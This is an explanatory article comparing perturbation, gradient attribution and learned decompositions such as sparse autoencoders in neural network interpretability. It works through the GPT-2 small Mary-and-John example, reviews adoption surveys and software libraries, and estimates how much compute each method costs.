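# Why neural network interpretability has relied on gradients and learned decompositions more than on direct perturbation

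## Three ways to find out what a part of a network does

Neural network interpretability is the study of how trained networks turn their inputs into outputs. No one writes a network's rules by hand. Instead, training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the resulting program, and much of their work is finding out what a particular part of it does. They can change the part and watch the output, estimate the effect of the change from a gradient without making it, or train a second model that splits the network's activity into new units and study those. Research on language models has come to rely heavily on gradients and learned units, and whether that reliance is justified depends on what each method can establish.

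### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers and produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run from text to logits. The network's weights are set during training and stay the same for every input, while its activations are the numbers it computes during a forward pass and differ from prompt to prompt.

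Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a picture of the layers that later work has widely adopted. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back, so that at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and whatever the earlier layers have added. With $x$ for the stream as it enters a layer, and leaving out some rescaling steps,

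$$x' = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

Addition helps interpretability because a researcher can remove or replace one term in the sum without changing the other terms at that point.

In the attention step, attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, based on the contents of their streams. It then uses these weights to mix the contents, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the stream. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of those numbers, applies a non-linear function to it, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the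 result. A component here means any part that a researcher can single out and change: a weight, a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a direction in the activations, which is a fixed weighted combination of several activations.

The gradient method works backward from the network's output. The derivative of any number computed from the output, with respect to some activation, is the rate at which that number would change if the activation moved a little. A backward pass computes this derivative for all the activations and weights together, going back layer by layer and multiplying by the local rate of change at each step (the chain rule of calculus). Networks learn by this algorithm, called backpropagation, so any software that can train a network can also compute gradients. Rumelhart and colleagues published it in 1986. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues,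 2024) points out that the 1986 paper was arguably also the first piece of mechanistic interpretability, since Rumelhart and colleagues went through the weights and activations of their small networks one by one to see what rule each encoded.

### One prompt and one number

The three approaches are easier to compare on a single example, and researchers often use the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used prompts of this kind to analyse GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Researchers use this model partly because it is tiny by present standards.

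To say whether a change to the network helped or hurt, a researcher needs one number to watch, the metric. Here it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John":

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}).$$

A single logit has no meaning on its own, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by $m$, then "Mary" is $e^m$ times as probable as "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference doesn't reflect the probability of those words, or the effect of any component that raises the logits of both names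 equally, so a head that only made names in general more likely would appear to have no effect.

### What each approach does with the prompt

Suppose the researcher suspects head 9.9, which is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero. With direct perturbation she runs the prompt and records $m$, then replaces the head's output with something else, runs the rest of the network again and compares. If the replacement is zero or an average over many sentences, she has performed an ablation. If it is the output of the same head on another prompt, say one with three unrelated names, she has performed activation patching. Mueller and colleagues write the result as an indirect effect,

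$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2)),$$

where $z_1$ is the value that the component takes by itself on prompt $x$, $z_2$ is the replacement, and "do" marks a value that the researcher has set by hand. What she gets is one number for one change to one component. It answers a counterfactual question: how far would the model still favour "Mary" if this head had produced that other output? Wang and colleagues did this for every head at the last word of the prompt, replacing only what reaches the logits without passing through another head. Few heads mattered. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the metric sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so those last two normally push against the right answer. Every such number costs another run of the model.

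Gradient-based attribution leaves the network as it is. The researcher runs the prompt forward, then runs one backward pass from the metric $m$ to get a slope for every activation in the model. She estimates the effect of changing each activation by multiplying its slope by the size of the change. If the slope is 0.5 and a patch would lower the activation by 2, she estimates that the metric would fall by 1. An actual rerun might show a fall of 0.3 or 3, because the slope is exact only at the starting point and can change as the activation moves. The slopes also show which small changes to the network's activations on this prompt would move the metric most, and slopes taken at the token vectors give a score to each word of the prompt. When the method is used to estimate the effect of a patch, it is called attribution patching. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*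 (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that scoring every connection in the network this way takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Mueller and colleagues call such scores "technically not causal", which is fair because the researcher hasn't intervened on the network.

Learned decomposition starts before the prompt arrives. The researcher has already trained a second model, most often a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the network's activations over a large body of other text. She now takes the residual stream at the final "to" in some layer, gives it to the autoencoder, and gets back an approximate sum,

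$$x \approx a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + a_3 f_3 + \dots,$$

in which each $f_j$ is a learned direction, a feature, and each $a_j$ is its strength on this prompt. The dictionary holds more features than the stream has numbers, but nearly all the strengths are zero. To learn what a feature stands for, she looks at other texts on which it is strong. On this prompt she might hope to find one that is active when a name has already occurred twice, though nothing guarantees that it exists. The list contains no verdict on "Mary" against "John". It answers a question about composition: what is this activation made of? Researchers want such a list because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, apparently because networks store more concepts than they have neurons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applied sparse features to this very task in GPT-2 small, looking for signs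 of failure in the activations. A feature that is present when the model fails has not thereby caused the failure, and Mueller and colleagues accordingly class sparse autoencoders as correlational until an intervention ties their features to behaviour.

### Units and scores

Perturbation and gradients are competing methods, because perturbation measures the effect of a change and a gradient estimates it. A researcher can use either to rank the same heads, and can check the estimate against the measurement. A decomposition supplies the parts to change, as an alternative to the heads and neurons that come with the network. Once a researcher has these parts, called features, she can ablate them, patch them or estimate their effects by multiplying their gradients by their activations, as she would with a head.

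The survey by Mueller and colleagues follows this division, treating the choice of unit in one part and the search for the units that matter in another. It also makes clear why researchers learn units at all. They can try each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but there are infinitely many directions, so some procedure has to propose a finite set. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists SAE features among the objects of study, next to neurons and heads, and puts causal attribution and gradient detection under methods for locating the objects that matter. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sorted attribution methods into perturbation, gradients and linear approximation, but conceded that methods based on sparse autoencoders did not fit, as one would expect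 if a decomposition is not a way of scoring. *MIB*, the benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) built for the field, also has separate tracks for finding the important components and connections and for turning activations into better units.

The division is not strict. Distributed alignment search, a method in the second of those tracks, uses gradient descent to find a direction such that swapping its value between two prompts changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. The perturbation in this method helps to choose the unit, but the researcher has to supply a hypothesis, which a sparse autoencoder doesn't require.

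### Faithful, necessary, sufficient

Each method produces an explanation that may be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation agrees with what the model does, and researchers usually test it by intervention. Wang and colleagues explain how the model handles the Mary and John sentences with a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they claim carries out the task. The circuit contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John", and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the outputs of the attention heads outside it with averages. The metric fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit alone kept 87% of it.

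That is a good score, but a high score does not rule out other explanations. A cruder circuit that left out several kinds of head came within 0.1 of the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test, completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the whole model still behave alike after losing the same heads. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the most damaging removals found sets of heads for which the metric differed by as much as 3.09 between the circuit and the model, which means the circuit was missing components the model could use. Benchmarks have also moved away from a single figure. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of a competition built on MIB, scores a method by the area under its faithfulness curve across circuits of different sizes, which rewards methods that get close to the model with few components.

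Faithfulness is a property of an explanation, but for a single component the useful terms are "necessary" and "sufficient". A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if supplying it alone restores the behaviour. A component can have one property without the other more often than one might think. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) matches each property to a direction of patching. In the example with "Mary" and "John", the altered prompt uses three other names, so the model has no reason to favour "Mary" over "John". Noising copies a head's activation from the altered run into the original run, and if the metric collapses, the head was necessary. Denoising copies the activation from the original run into the altered run, and if the metric recovers, the head was sufficient.

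Noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, but neither result implies the other. If a component C produces "Mary" only when A and B both supply the right signal, noising either one breaks the answer, so both are necessary. Denoising A alone does not restore the answer, because B's signal still comes from the wrong names. If C instead needs only one of them, denoising either A or B restores the answer, and noising either one changes nothing because the other still supplies the right signal. A researcher who patched in only one direction would therefore miss A and B in one of these networks. Software has started to include this distinction. The library *reward-lens* (2026), built for models that score the answers of other models, offers noising for necessity, denoising for sufficiency, and zero ablation as a separate mode for measuring the plain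 effect of removal.

Whether a component is necessary or sufficient also depends on what the rest of the network is doing. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Mover Heads at once, the metric dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. By a strict test those heads were not necessary, although they do most of the copying in the intact model. Sufficiency is also hard to interpret, because an activation late in the network already contains the results of earlier computation, and restoring it restores those results too. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer maps the pair to "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, even though the neuron could not have produced it without the head.

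## What researchers publish and what practitioners choose

Counts of papers and users can partly show whether gradients and learned units lead interpretability research. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) counted 617 explainability papers from the leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for *Position*, an ICML 2026 paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability. They date the papers to 2023 and 2024, although their results also include ICLR 2025. They searched abstracts for words such as "interpretable", then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to pick out the relevant papers and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each one claims.

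By these answers, 31% of the papers were mainly about concept-based explanations, which describe a model through higher-level properties rather than single words or pixels. This category includes SAEs. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 19%, and feature attribution, which scores parts of the input by their influence on the output, accounted for 18%. The "features" in feature attribution are input features, not learned directions. A paper could belong to several categories.

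The figures are rough. To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). Since there were 20 different questions, that is about one check per question, too few to test the three topic labels well. The percentages are also unweighted averages over six conference editions of very different sizes. Mechanistic interpretability rose from 8% at ICML 2023, which contributed only a few dozen papers, to 30% at ICLR 2025, while feature attribution moved between 11% and 25% with no steady trend. Results also depend on the field. At ACL 2025, a conference on language processing, 27% of the explainability papers were about mechanistic interpretability and 9% about feature attribution. At CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, 8% were about mechanistic interpretability and 23% about feature attribution.

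Even with perfect labels, the count could not show whether researchers use perturbation less than gradients or learned decompositions, because none of the 20 questions was about perturbation. A study that patches every attention head, as Wang and colleagues did, goes in the same category as one that ranks heads by gradient. The 31% also can't be read as the share of papers that use SAEs, because half of all the papers were about models designed to be interpretable, and concepts can be part of such a design instead of something researchers extract afterwards. The count does support the claim that learned or designed concepts were a more common topic than input attribution. It covers only ICLR 2025 papers, which researchers submitted in autumn 2024, before Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority in March 2025.

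### Methods in use

The ranking is different among people who apply these methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had explained the behaviour of already trained models, and asked each about a recent project. Respondents could name more than one approach: 70.6% chose feature attribution, 29.4% concept-based explanations and 11.8% (four people) mechanistic interpretability. Their goals explain this better than companies lagging behind research, since 70.6% of respondents (the same figure by coincidence) worked in universities and only 17.6% in industry. Most wanted to find patterns in data, increase trust or debug a model, and a score for each input is often enough for that.

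When asked why they had picked a method, 52.9% of respondents said it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% said it was popular. Only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it, and 23.5% had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. A method can evidently become standard without much testing by the people who use it, so popularity is poor evidence of any method's quality.

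Feature attribution includes LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that change parts of the input and observe the output, so the 70.6% does not measure the use of gradients alone. The survey recorded 16 attribution techniques but did not report how many of them use gradients.

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people from industry and universities between September 2023 and September 2024. Eight mentioned SHAP and seven mentioned LIME, both perturbation methods. Six mentioned gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one. The published summary lists perturbation at 15 out of 15 and gradients at 6 out of 15, but the 15 may be the sum of eight and seven, which would count anyone who mentioned both SHAP and LIME twice. Still, more people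 mentioned SHAP alone than all the gradient methods together.

Most of these interviewees worked on classification, such as detecting hate speech or matching résumés to jobs, and some told Dhaini and colleagues that their usual methods became infeasible on large language models. Perturbation's lead in this small sample may therefore not extend to the models that mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly study.

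Preferences differ in other fields. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 17 uses of SHAP and seven of Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to make heat maps of images, in studies that tested explanations on healthcare users. In computer vision, by contrast, gradient methods predominate, according to a 2021 source cited in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024). That paper tested mainly gradient methods for this reason, and it left out LIME and the standard form of SHAP partly because vision researchers use them less.

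SHAP is a family of methods, so a count of "SHAP" users includes an unknown number of people who computed gradients. One member, GradientSHAP, averages gradients over several baselines. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* classes it as a perturbation method, while Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, class it as a gradient method.

### Software and released dictionaries

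If convenience decides so many choices, the available software should matter a good deal, but convenience does not clearly favour gradients for explaining single predictions. Gradients are easy to obtain because frameworks such as PyTorch already compute them for training. However, LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, so they also work on a model that a company offers solely through an online service, where users have no access to gradients.

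Attribution libraries have narrowed the difference further. INTERPRETO, the Python library that Poché and colleagues describe, offers four perturbation methods and six gradient methods for language models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The user loads a model, creates an "explainer" and applies it to a text. Switching between the two families only requires naming a different explainer. Perturbation typically needs 10 to 100 forward passes, while gradient methods need 5 to 20 gradient computations. Each gradient computation takes a forward pass plus a backward pass, which uses about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the two ranges overlap. On a short text with a few dozen words to score, gradients save little compute. They save much more when a researcher wants scores for thousands of internal components.

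Learned decompositions need more preparation. INTERPRETO splits the model at a chosen layer, collects activations from a set of texts, trains a decomposition on them, labels the resulting concepts and estimates how much each one matters. Poché and colleagues ran a small example, 20 concepts from 100 news texts, in under three minutes on a consumer graphics card, but large SAEs can take hours. Because the library makes this last estimate from gradients, a user who follows the standard steps combines learned units with gradient scores and never ablates a concept. Poché and colleagues advise confirming the findings with ablations and other checks, which take additional work.

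Researchers who use published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can skip the most resource-intensive work, collecting activations and training, and start from the features. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs with millions of features for Llama-3.1-8B. People can also look features up in Neuronpedia, an online reference. This convenience also draws research towards models and layers that somebody has already decomposed.

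Researchers who want to patch activations also have good tools. Ordinary deep-learning software is built for training and has no simple way to swap one head's output partway through a run. TransformerLens, originally developed by Neel Nanda, solves this with hooks, which are functions that the researcher attaches to a point in the network and that run whenever the forward pass reaches it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explains that a hook can store, change, remove or replace an activation. An ablation or a patch therefore takes only a few lines of code.

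*The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compares eight packages, including TransformerLens and GRADIEND itself. The table shows the results for three general toolkits for studying a model's internals and for SAELens, which trains SAEs.

| Library | Changes activations during a run | Learns features | Learns a feature that the user specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | yes | no | no |
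| pyvene | yes | yes | yes |
| NNsight | yes | no | no |
| SAELens | yes | yes | no |

Drechsel and Herbold's comparison counts only what a library supports as a main use. They made it to position their own package, which learns directions from gradients and writes them permanently into the weights. But they had no reason to overstate the other libraries' support for activation patching, and they credit all four with it. Researchers who use SAELens to learn features can also use it to intervene on the running model, and INTERPRETO relies on NNsight to access the activations of Hugging Face models. A shortage of software therefore cannot explain why researchers would prefer gradients to patching. A more plausible reason is the number of times patching has to rerun the model.

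### Finding components and testing them

Many researchers use gradients and perturbation one after the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses quickly and exact activation patching for checking the most promising ones. Sawant and Krejčí describe a similar cycle for the whole field, in which researchers decompose a network, hypothesize what the parts do, and test the hypothesis, for instance with an intervention. If the test fails, they revise the parts or the hypothesis and start again.

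Perturbation is thus the main method of verification, at least as a standard that researchers accept. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) calls intervening on activations "the backbone of mechanistic interpretability", which suggests that researchers have not neglected the method.

Researchers do not always apply the standard strictly. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), which calls for interpretability papers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, examined ten papers on circuits, SAEs and related methods. Five used a validation score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions under which the score would establish it, and three more did so in part. For patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a normally inactive pathway in the network. Some of the scores came from interventions, but others required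 none, such as those measuring whether a feature represents a single concept. Lin and Liu selected the ten papers by hand and one person coded them, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is. It does show that prominent work, including the circuit study by Wang and colleagues, can fall short.

Researchers have used perturbation for discovery, the search for components worth testing, more than a claim of gradient dominance would suggest. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists studies that used activation patching to find where language models handle arithmetic, recall facts, continue sequences and represent whether a statement is true. ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, also uses patching and removes a connection if patching it changes the metric by less than a set threshold. Zhang and colleagues call patching and ablation the "gold standard for localization"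 and identify heavy computation as their main drawback.

None of the available counts compares gradients with patching inside networks, so the claim that gradients dominate discovery is based on what researchers do in practice and how much compute each method needs. The claim is most convincing for large searches. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small is easy, but patching each of the millions of features in a set like Llama Scope, one at a time and on many prompts, takes so much compute that researchers need a faster way to rank the features first. The evidence for learned decompositions is somewhat better, because concept-based work was the most common of the three main topics in the conference papers, though that category includes more than SAEs. The broader claim that gradients and learned decompositions are used more than perturbation does not hold for verification, where perturbation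 is the standard, or for applied work as a whole, where SHAP and LIME are at least as common as gradients outside computer vision. It does hold for discovery, where researchers rely on learned units to decide what to look at, and on gradients when there are too many candidates to perturb one by one.

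## How a perturbation experiment works and what it costs

A perturbation experiment compares two runs of the same network that differ in one thing the researcher has changed. The researcher chooses which part to change, what to replace it with, which inputs to use and which number to read from the output. These choices affect the result, and the number of parts and inputs determines how many times the network has to run.

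### Covering part of an image

The simplest perturbation experiment changes only the input. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier recognised the object in a picture or relied on its surroundings. They covered part of the picture with a grey square, ran the classifier, recorded the probability of the correct class, then moved the square and repeated. This procedure, called occlusion, produces a map of how much the probability falls when each region is hidden. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". With the face hidden and the ball still visible, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball".

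Zeiler and Fergus also identified the group of units in the last convolutional layer that responded most strongly to each picture. For a picture of a car, the strongest group responded to some text on the car, but covering a wheel harmed the classification more than covering the text did. A strong activation is therefore poor evidence that the output depends on it, which is the main reason to perturb a network instead of only observing it.

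Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write occlusion of one input feature at a time as

$$R_i = S(x) - S(x_{[x_i=0]}),$$

where $S$ is the score of the class and $x_{[x_i=0]}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to zero. A positive $R_i$ means that the input feature supported the class. The result depends on how much the researcher removes at once. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map centred on the main subject of the picture only when the squares were large. The experiments in *Grad-CAM* (2016) used squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide, and 35 gave a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Large squares are also much cheaper. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels to test one by one, but 49 squares of 35 pixels are enough to cover it.

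### Choosing the replacement value

A language model has no obvious internal equivalent of a grey square, so researchers replace a component's output in different ways. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, chosen at random. Suppose one activation is 6 on the prompt of interest, averages 5 over other prompts and is 2 on the randomly chosen prompt. Zero ablation lowers it by 6, mean ablation by 1 and resample ablation by 4, so the three methods can easily give different results for the same component.

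Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation for their study of the "Mary" and "John" sentences because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant. Zero ablation also gave noisy results. Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the averaged prompts and keeps whatever they share, so the choice of prompts matters. Every sentence in the original set repeats a name, so an average over that set would have preserved the signal that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, and only over sentences built from the same template, so that each position kept its grammatical role.

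Researchers still disagree about which value should replace an ablated component's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose searching for the constant that harms the model's performance least.

### Copying activations between prompts

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend activation patching over ablation in most situations, because a well-chosen second prompt limits the change to one piece of information. In their example, a researcher wants to know where a model retrieves the location of the Colosseum. She runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs "The Colosseum is in", but replaces the output of one MLP layer with the saved output and lets the later layers compute from there. She compares the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an unaltered run, then repeats the replacement for each of the other layers. Testing all 144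 attention heads of GPT-2 small this way takes 146 runs per pair of prompts: one to save the activations, one for comparison and one for each head.

If she had set the layer to zero, she would also have removed any information it carried about the sentence's language or the fact that it describes a location. The patch leaves that information in place because both prompts share it. To find where the model represents the language, she could patch from an Italian translation instead. But patching can't find components that treat the two prompts alike. A patch between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can show which components distinguish the two people, but it will miss any that only establish that the answer is a country.

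The Colosseum experiment uses noising, so it tests whether a component is necessary for the answer "Rome". To test whether the component is sufficient, the researcher would use denoising, patching from the Colosseum prompt into the Louvre run. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using prompts that differ only slightly when searching for components, and a wide range of prompts when confirming a finished circuit.

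Some tasks come with suitable pairs. *reward-lens*, the library for models that score answers, uses the preferred and rejected answers in those models' training data. It divides the effect of a patch by the original score difference, so a value of 1 means the patch removed the preference entirely.

The choice of metric also affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Measured by probability, a component that always adds the same amount to the logit would therefore seem important on some prompts and negligible on others. The rank of the correct word is worse for searching, since it changes only when the word overtakes another. They trust the logit difference most, but it can also be misleading. In denoising, the wrong answer usually has a much higher logit than the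 right one in the altered run, so a patch that merely damages the model can bring the two logits closer together and look like a partial recovery. Checking each logit separately shows whether this has happened.

### Following a single path

A patched activation affects every later component that uses it, so an ordinary patch shows that a head matters but not which route its influence takes. Suppose that in one network, head A affects the output only through head B. In a second network, A writes to the output directly, and B also reads A's signal and adjusts its strength. Patching A could give the same result in both. With path patching, the researcher changes only what A passes directly to the output and keeps B's contribution fixed, so the metric changes only in the second network.

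Wang and colleagues introduced path patching and used it to work backward through GPT-2 small. After finding the Name Mover Heads, which write the answer, they patched the paths from other heads into the part of the Name Mover Heads that determines where they attend. Patching the paths from four heads lowered the logit difference, and they then studied what those four heads did.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. The researcher lists the paths that she believes matter, feeds the original text through them and feeds a different text through all the others. If she is right, the output stays the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure how close she came by

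$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with the other paths replaced}}{\text{average change with all paths replaced}}.$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the standard explanation, one head marks each token with the token before it. An induction head in a later layer then attends to a token marked "N" and copies it. They tested this explanation in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, counting only changes to the paths through its two induction heads. The simplest version explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. When they allowed the induction heads to receive information about a token through any first-layer head at the relevant position, the figure rose to 48.6%, which still left about half of the effect unexplained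 even though the explanation named the right heads.

The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so a researcher can use this method to test a hypothesis about paths but cannot try every set of them.

### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the repeated patching that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a network of components joined by connections. It starts at the output and works backward, replacing what passes along one connection with its value on an altered prompt. It then measures how far the output has moved from that of the full model, using the KL divergence $D$, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. ACDC removes the connection permanently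 if

$$D(\text{model}, \text{circuit without it}) - D(\text{model}, \text{circuit with it}) < \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold set by the user. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had identified all 68 by hand. On the "Mary" and "John" task, it found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had reported, and those nine were enough to perform the task. The search took 8 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, using 50 prompts and treating each head as a single unit. Some larger searches, which kept more than a tenth of the connections, took several hours.

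ACDC missed the heads that make the right answer less likely. It recovered them only at a much lower threshold, where it kept 443 connections and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not found. Those extra heads may be errors, but they may also be real parts of the mechanism, because the manually identified circuit used to judge ACDC is incomplete.

ACDC is fast because it tests each connection once instead of trying every combination, but this means it can miss redundant components, such as two heads that can each produce the answer alone. It deletes the first head it tests and keeps the second, which is then essential. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer with this structure, and ACDC found only one of the two heads. The results can depend just as much on the replacement value. On two small models whose algorithms the researchers knew in advance, ACDC did poorly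 when it replaced activations with those from other inputs, but recovered the exact circuits when it replaced them with zeros.

### LIME and SHAP

Redundancy causes the same problem for inputs. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains "great" or "superb", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives each a score of zero. LIME and SHAP avoid this by removing several input features together.

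LIME creates many altered copies of an input and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple linear model to the predictions, giving more weight to copies close to the original (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*). The linear model's coefficients become the scores. For images, LIME hides whole regions instead of single pixels. The scores describe the model only near one input, and only as well as a linear approximation can.

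SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the payoff as a function $v(S)$, the model's output when only the input features in a set $S$ are present. One common way to make the others "absent" is to replace them with reference values. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ input features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

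$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is added to the features already present, taken over every order in which the features could be added. In the review, let the output be 1 for positive and 0 otherwise. Adding "great" raises the output from 0 to 1 if it comes before "superb" and changes nothing if it comes after. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

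Each input feature can be present or absent, so there are $2^n$ possible sets, and the formula uses $v$ for every one. An exact calculation therefore takes $2^n$ evaluations unless the model's structure allows a shortcut. The 13 words of the "Mary" and "John" prompt need 8,192 evaluations, and a 30-word sentence needs more than a billion. If the researcher averages over several reference values for the absent words, each evaluation takes several runs. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, evaluates only a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear model to the results. It works much like LIME, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

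### The cost for GPT-2 small

The same counting applies to the internal components of a model. Besides its 144 heads, GPT-2 small has an MLP with 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 neurons in all. Testing every neuron once takes 36,864 forward passes per prompt. A researcher who wants to find redundant neurons has to remove at least two at a time, and the number of pairs is

$$\frac{36{,}864 \times 36{,}863}{2} = 679{,}458{,}816.$$

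The times below assume 100 prompts and a graphics card that processes 1,000 short prompts per second, a round number chosen for illustration.

| What the researcher changes | Forward passes per prompt | Time for 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Each attention or MLP layer | 24 | 2.4 seconds |
| Each head | 144 | 14 seconds |
| Each pair of heads | 10,296 | 17 minutes |
| Each neuron | 36,864 | 61 minutes |
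| Each pair of neurons | 679,458,816 | 2.2 years |

These counts assume that each change applies to the whole prompt. To find out at which word a neuron matters, the researcher has to test each position separately. The "Mary" and "John" prompt has 14 tokens, including the comma, so the number of passes for single neurons rises to 516,096. Larger models have more neurons to test, and each pass takes more computation. With ten times as many neurons and ten times the computation per pass, the same search takes 100 times as much computation.

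More careful replacements take longer to compute. Abhishek and Kamath describe an image method that averages over plausible contents for each hidden patch instead of painting it grey. On VGG-16, an image classifier, it took an average of 70 minutes to explain one prediction, even with a graphics card.

### Reducing the number of runs

A researcher can make these experiments faster without losing accuracy. A change in layer 9 cannot affect layers 0 to 8, so she can save their activations once and restart each run from layer 9. When she perturbs each layer in turn, this avoids about half of the computation. She can also process many altered copies of a prompt in one batch, which takes the same amount of arithmetic but uses the graphics card more efficiently, up to the limit of its memory.

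Testing components in groups takes fewer runs, but effects within a group can cancel. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.0 and 10.7 are in the same layer and push the logit difference in opposite directions, so a single test of that layer would show only their net effect. Group size can also change the conclusion. The model still performed the task well when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP layer except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later MLP layers together.

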